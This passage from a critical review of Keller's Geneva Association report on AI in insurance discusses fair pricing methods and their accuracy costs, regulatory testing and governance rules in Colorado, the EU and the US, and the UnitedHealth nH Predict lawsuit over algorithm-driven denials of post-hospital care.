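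Insurers face a simpler conflict. If two groups have different expected losses, premiums that match those losses cannot have the same average. Barry and Charpentier describe another conflict, using the EU's ban on setting premiums by sex. If insurers ignore sex, other variables partly replace it and the averages for men and women still differ. If insurers use sex to make the averages equal, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical pay different prices. The single premium of 150 francs achieves both equal averages and equal prices for otherwise identical people, because it ignores every difference in risk. Barry and Charpentier overlook this case when they say that the two aims can never go together.

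### Why actuarial fairness is hard to test

Keller defines an actuarially fair premium as one that "corresponds to the actual risk". Nobody can observe an individual's actual risk. An insurer can compare premiums with losses, but it sees only whether a house burned down this year, not how likely that was. Barry and Charpentier note that actuaries have long imagined a variable that would describe each person's risk perfectly, and that this variable is never known.

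An insurer can observe only the average loss of people it treats as similar. For an A member in the city, the average is 100 francs among members of the same group, 180 among residents of the same district and 150 among all customers. A premium set at any of these averages treats similar people alike, so it could pass as actuarially fair. In 1909, a Kansas regulator defined fair rating as treating similar people alike but did not settle who counts as similar.

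Actuarial fairness is still of some use for testing how premiums treat different groups. If men and women both pay 700 francs, but men cost the insurer 700 on average and women 600, the insurer is overcharging the women. An insurer can also reject one model because another predicts losses better. But somebody has to choose which groups to compare and which variables to allow, and that choice needs a reason other than actuarial fairness. Keller's advice that insurers should draw on existing norms such as actuarial ethics therefore doesn't resolve the hardest question, which is how to make that choice.

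### Trading fairness against accuracy

Researchers have recently tried to measure how much accuracy is lost when premiums are made fairer. Boonen and colleagues compared several pricing methods on 100,000 car liability policies, with sex as the protected trait. The table gives their results for the machine learning method XGBoost. The error is in the same units as the claims, and a ratio of 100% would mean that men and women paid the same on average.

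| Pricing method | Prediction error | Lower average premium as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, including sex | 459.10 | 74% |
| Sex removed | 462.37 | 89% |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.30 | 88% |
| Other variables adjusted for sex | 465.78 | 95% |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 94% |

The discrimination-free price did no better than simply removing sex at narrowing the gap between men's and women's average premiums. According to Boonen and colleagues, women went from paying less than men to paying more after sex was removed, because age stood in for it. The largest increase in error was only about 1.5%, but that is weak evidence that fairer pricing sacrifices little accuracy. Most of the error comes from the randomness of accidents, as with the French claims data, so a small change in total error can hide large changes in what individuals pay. In these data, young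 women paid more than their expected losses under the fairer methods and young men paid less.

Adjusting the other variables for sex brought the averages closest together. The insurer subtracts from each variable the part that a customer's sex predicts. Boonen and colleagues regard the resulting prices as free of gender, but the insurer must know a new customer's sex to do the subtraction. A man and a woman with otherwise identical details then have different adjusted values and may pay different premiums, which is the trade-off that Barry and Charpentier described.

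The combined model uses a neural network to blend two of the methods. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the best, produced a range of compromises between accuracy and three kinds of fairness. The researchers then picked one by giving weights of 0.3 each to accuracy, equal averages, and similar treatment of similar people, and 0.1 to independence from the customer's sex. Other weights could have led to a different winner, so an insurer using this method still has to make an explicit ethical choice when it sets the weights.

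*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) reduces the choice to one number, α. Among customers with the same permitted details, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. The protected trait can count in full at α = 0 and not at all at α = 1. The premiums for each such set of customers must also cover the set's expected losses, and the method minimises prediction error within these limits. For the country district in the example, an α of 0.8 gives premiums of about 117 francs for A and 146 for B, instead of 100 and 200.

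How much a higher α increases the squared error depends on the data. In a simulation where women's losses were much higher than men's, raising α from 0.01 to 0.99 made the error almost eight times as large. On American health insurance data, an α of 0.8 raised it by less than 3%, but 0.99 raised it by 64%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the discrimination-free price did not cover expected losses on the health data or in either of the simulations they used for the comparison.

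Their alternative has two drawbacks. When α is below 1, premiums may still depend directly on the protected trait, so a European insurer could not use the method for sex. At α = 1, which Zhang and colleagues call solidarity, the group label is no longer used, but the requirement that each district's premiums cover its own costs produces the premiums of 120 and 180 francs again. The proxy and its gap of 36 francs therefore remain.

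### Testing in practice

Keller advises insurers to choose a definition of fairness for each use of AI and to measure the results, and gives two examples. One is the insurer with the nine tests, which check whether its pricing models meet the expectations of the modelling team, business partners and regulators. Mixed teams also examine the models. Keller does not say what the tests measure or whether any model has failed them. A model can meet those expectations and still be unfair if they are wrong.

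The other example is the Dutch Insurance Association's "solidarity monitor", which tracks the spread of premiums and whether individuals can still get cover. Keller reports no findings from it. The monitor measures something that comparisons between protected groups can miss, since men and women could pay the same on average while the sickest of both could not afford insurance. Some regulators go beyond monitoring and limit the ratio of the highest premium to the lowest. In the pricing example, that ratio is 2 when the insurer prices by group and 1.5 when it prices by district.

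A 2021 Colorado law bans insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits, and from using outside data, algorithms or predictive models that have this effect, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would make life insurers test their models for such discrimination, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023).

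The division has found it easier to regulate how insurers manage their models than to define a fair result. It extended its governance rules from life insurers to car and health insurers in October 2025, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports. The rules require insurers to describe their tests for unfair discrimination in an annual report. But the division had not adopted a testing standard, so in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) it excused life insurers from including this description in their 2024 and 2025 reports. It said it would expect the description in later years.

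In June 2026 the division dropped that deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers don't have to describe any such tests until the division adopts a testing regulation. The state's new law on automated decisions doesn't require this either, because it exempts insurers subject to the 2021 requirements, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

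## The recommendations, their reception and later rules

Keller ends by recommending that insurers write internal guidelines for using AI, decide who is responsible for it, and train their staff. A company can do all of this on its own. The recommendations are mildly worded, and in the research brief Keller calls them actions that insurers "should consider".

The guidelines would help staff weigh the benefits and risks of each use of AI, including explainability and fairness. Keller wants actuaries, risk managers, data scientists and data protection officers to write them together. That list leaves out claims handlers, who see what happens when a system gets a case wrong, and anyone who represents customers.

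On governance, Keller asks insurers to make particular people, committees or departments accountable, and to give them the skills and authority they need. Insurers should also have "triggers and escalation", which presumably means agreed warning signs and a way to raise problems with someone more senior. A central team, perhaps under a data ethics officer, can apply the same standards across the company, but may seem remote from the business and its customers. Insurers can instead leave responsibility with local businesses. They must decide whether to add AI to their existing arrangements for risk, IT or compliance, or to create a new body that works closely with risk management. Under any model, the people making key decisions should collectively understand data science, actuarial work, law and regulation.

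Keller doesn't say which model is best, because that depends on a company's structure and culture. This is reasonable, since an insurer with one product in one country has little need for a central office to keep subsidiaries consistent. But Keller could have given an example of a trigger for reviewing a system, such as customers starting to win more of their appeals against a claims system's results.

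The training would cover the company's own guidelines and the benefits and risks of AI. Keller wants it to reach managers at all levels, staff who make decisions, and agents and others who deal with customers.

### Rating the significance of an AI use

Keller suggests that insurers govern AI more closely where it can affect people more, a measure the report calls significance of impact. A coloured grid gives examples of low, medium and high significance. One side shows whether the AI changes the logic of a decision or the data behind it, and the other shows whether the insurer uses it for customer engagement, underwriting and pricing, or claims.

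| What the AI changes | Examples in the grid | Significance, according to Keller's text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither logic nor data | Chatbots; software that extracts information from documents | Probably low |
| Logic | Targeted advertising; pricing with traditional data; fraud detection; automated claims triage | May be higher |
| Logic and data sources | Automated advice using external data; pricing and price optimisation using lifestyle data | May be highest |

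Keller adds that customer engagement may matter less than deciding payouts, and that underwriting and pricing may matter most, especially if they could exclude customers. The grid is only an illustration, and Keller says insurers must assess each use on its merits.

The grid is easy to apply because a manager can usually tell whether a system involves a new model or new data. But it measures how new the method is, not how much harm it can do. The health insurer's software that reads photographs of medical bills and matches them with the patient's cover would probably rank low, because the rules of cover have not changed. A new pricing model that changed most premiums by 2 francs would rank higher. Yet if the software misread the diagnosis on 1% of 200,000 bills, 2,000 customers could get the wrong answer about their cover.

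Keller warns elsewhere in the report that small errors do widespread harm when one model handles every case, but the grid doesn't account for the number of people affected. It also leaves out how easily an employee can overrule the system and how quickly a customer can get a mistake corrected.

### A lawsuit over denied care

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows why these omissions matter. It concerns Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide the cover of Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool, nH Predict, that compares a patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, at 91. According to Potter (2026), in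 *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override doctors' judgement and cut off care patients needed. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replies that the tool only supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

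The rating of nH Predict on Keller's grid depends on which side is right. If the tool in effect decides when payment stops, it changes the logic of a decision about payouts and deserves close control. If it only informs physicians, who decide as before, an insurer could argue that the logic has not changed and give the tool a low rating. Because insurers rate their own tools under Keller's scheme, a company could put a powerful tool under light supervision just by describing it as an aid.

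Having a person make the final decision is not enough either. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. In a separate case against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A better grid would cover how long the reviewer spends on a case, what information the reviewer has, and what happens to a reviewer who often disagrees with the machine.

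Potter explains that the 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint in the UnitedHealth case, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If patients appealed 200 out of 100,000 denials and won 180 times, nobody would have checked the other 99,800. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. Reversal rates are also high across Medicare Advantage. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for treatment approval, patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The 90% figure is therefore a good reason to investigate the algorithm but does not measure its accuracy.

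A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, but internal records might. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on many subjects, some going back to January 2017, partly so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after the change.

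The order also covers material about UnitedHealth's internal AI review board and the names of its members. UnitedHealth therefore has the kind of board Keller recommends. The board's existence matters less than whether it examined nH Predict and had the power to stop its use.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied insurance claims. On 13 February 2025, a federal judge let the breach of contract claims proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). ArentFox Schiff explains that these claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court dismissed other legal claims because federal Medicare law took precedence over them.

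The plaintiffs want damages partly because, they argue, the policies were worth less than customers paid. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence years earlier. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) required both sides in September to propose new deadlines.

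### What the advice leaves out

Keller makes no recommendations to regulators, although the Geneva Association's mission includes advising policymakers. Its 2019 report on trust in insurance had separate advice for insurers, customers and regulators, according to the association's annual report for that year.

Keller also doesn't ask insurers to submit to outside audits. The report lists certificates and published audits only as ways to explain a decision, so a company could follow all three recommendations without letting an outsider examine its models. This lack of outside access was a problem in the nH Predict case, where patients' lawyers spent more than two years in court before they obtained the right to see how the company used its tool.

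Keller also does not suggest how an insurer could tell whether the recommendations had worked. An insurer might track the share of denials that customers overturn on appeal, or how often its AI committee rejects or changes a proposed use. Without such figures, a company can report that it has a policy, a committee and a training course even if its decisions have not changed.

Keller's stated aim is to earn customers' trust. In the association's survey for its 2019 report on trust, half of the respondents indicated that more trust in insurers and intermediaries would encourage them to buy more insurance. But the survey did not test whether internal guidelines, committees or training, which customers seldom see, make them more trusting.

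### A quiet reception

Keller's report seems to have attracted little public discussion. It is still on the association's website, with summaries in English, Chinese and Japanese. The trade publication Asia Insurance Post reprinted the research brief almost in full, without comment. The expert group of the EU's insurance supervisor listed the report as a reference in 2021, and the association cited it in its 2023 work on AI regulation.

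The association has twice misreported the recommendations. Its annual report for 2019 lists them as establishing internal guidelines and policies, developing and adopting guidelines and policies, and training, which leaves out governance. The *Annual Report 2020* repeats the passage almost word for word. This was probably a copying error, since the research brief gives all three correctly, but members who read only the annual reports would not have learned that Keller wanted them to make someone accountable.

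The 2020 annual report also describes public webinars on the association's studies of floods, pandemic risk and digital health, but mentions none on Keller's report. The series began after Keller's report came out, which may explain the difference.

### The European expert group's principles

The most useful comparison is with six principles published in 2021 by an expert group convened by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). They are proportionality, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human oversight, data governance and record keeping, and robustness and performance. The principles represent the views of the group's members and not necessarily those of EIOPA.

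Much of this resembles Keller's advice. Both reports recommend closer control of uses with a greater impact, clear responsibilities and staff training. The European group's report lists Keller's among its references, and Lutz Wilhelmy of Swiss Re, one of the group's three chairs, belonged to the working group behind Keller's report. These links don't show that Keller influenced the principles, since a common source could explain much of the resemblance. The European group says it drew in particular on the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which Keller had also used.

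Unlike Keller, who discusses them briefly or not at all, the group treats human oversight, data governance and robustness as separate principles. It wants insurers to hold data from outside suppliers to the same standards as their own, and to make sure that AI systems are robust even when another company built them. It also asks them to keep records for high-impact uses so that someone can trace and audit what the system did.

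Keller's grid could be misread on this point, so the group says that a use which needs little explanation may still need strict control over its data and technology. For example, customers may not care how the software that reads medical bills recognises a diagnosis, but they do need it to be right.

The group goes further than Keller on price optimisation. It says insurers should avoid practices that aim to charge people as much as they are willing to pay, or to settle claims for as little as they are willing to accept. With price optimisation, an insurer could charge a customer who rarely compares prices 260 francs and another customer 220, although both have an expected loss of 200 francs. Keller includes price optimisation in the grid as a use for insurers to assess and notes that some jurisdictions restrict it. The group also stresses that an insurer must always prove fraud, so human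 oversight is essential when software flags a claim as suspicious. Keller's grid includes fraud detection without this warning.

### The association's later positions

The association returned to the use of customer data in 2022 and turned to regulation the following year. In a press release, it acknowledged concerns about privacy, discrimination and the slow pace of regulation, and called for rules that protect customers "without compromising innovation" (Geneva Association, 2023). It preferred building on existing insurance rules to a single AI law for every sector.

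A reasonable argument for relying on existing insurance rules is that insurance supervisors already know the difference between pricing a risk and discriminating unfairly, which a general AI regulator would have to learn. But those rules help only if they cover the problem and supervisors have the expertise to enforce them. Insurers also have an interest in keeping the rules and supervisors they know, so their preference is weak evidence that the rules are enough.

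In 2025 the association published a survey of 6,000 customers about generative AI, which produces text and images. Respondents said they wanted both the efficiency of AI and human empathy. This suggests that insurers should keep staff available when they introduce chatbots, which Keller's grid treats as a minor use. But these stated preferences don't show whether people trust an insurer more after it adopts guidelines or trains its staff.

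### What regulators now expect

Regulators have since turned much of Keller's voluntary advice into expectations, and in some cases into law. In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion on AI governance and risk management, addressed to national supervisors. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, without creating new legal duties. Supervisors should expect insurers to document their approach to AI, assign responsibilities and train the relevant staff, in proportion to the risk. These expectations cover all three of Keller's recommendations, and EIOPA adds others on data, records, human oversight and the reliability of systems.

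The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A company that develops such a system must have written policies and a framework of accountability, though insurers can largely meet this duty through the governance that financial law already requires. For insurers, this partly settles Keller's choice between existing and new structures in favour of existing ones. Companies that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to trained people with real authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

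Like Keller, EU lawmakers prioritised underwriting and pricing. The AI Act's insurance category does not include claims, so a private health insurer's tool for ending payments would not be high-risk under it. To oversee such a tool, supervisors would have to rely on ordinary insurance law and EIOPA's opinion. Developers of high-risk insurance systems can generally check their own compliance, so the Act does not fill the gap Keller left on outside audits.

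In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, made up of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. By late 2025 about two dozen states had issued it in some form. Regulators in those states expect an insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems, with senior managers who answer to the board, staff training and checks on outside suppliers. They can request the documents during an investigation. The bulletin would have done little to help Lokken's family, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and overrides most state insurance rules.
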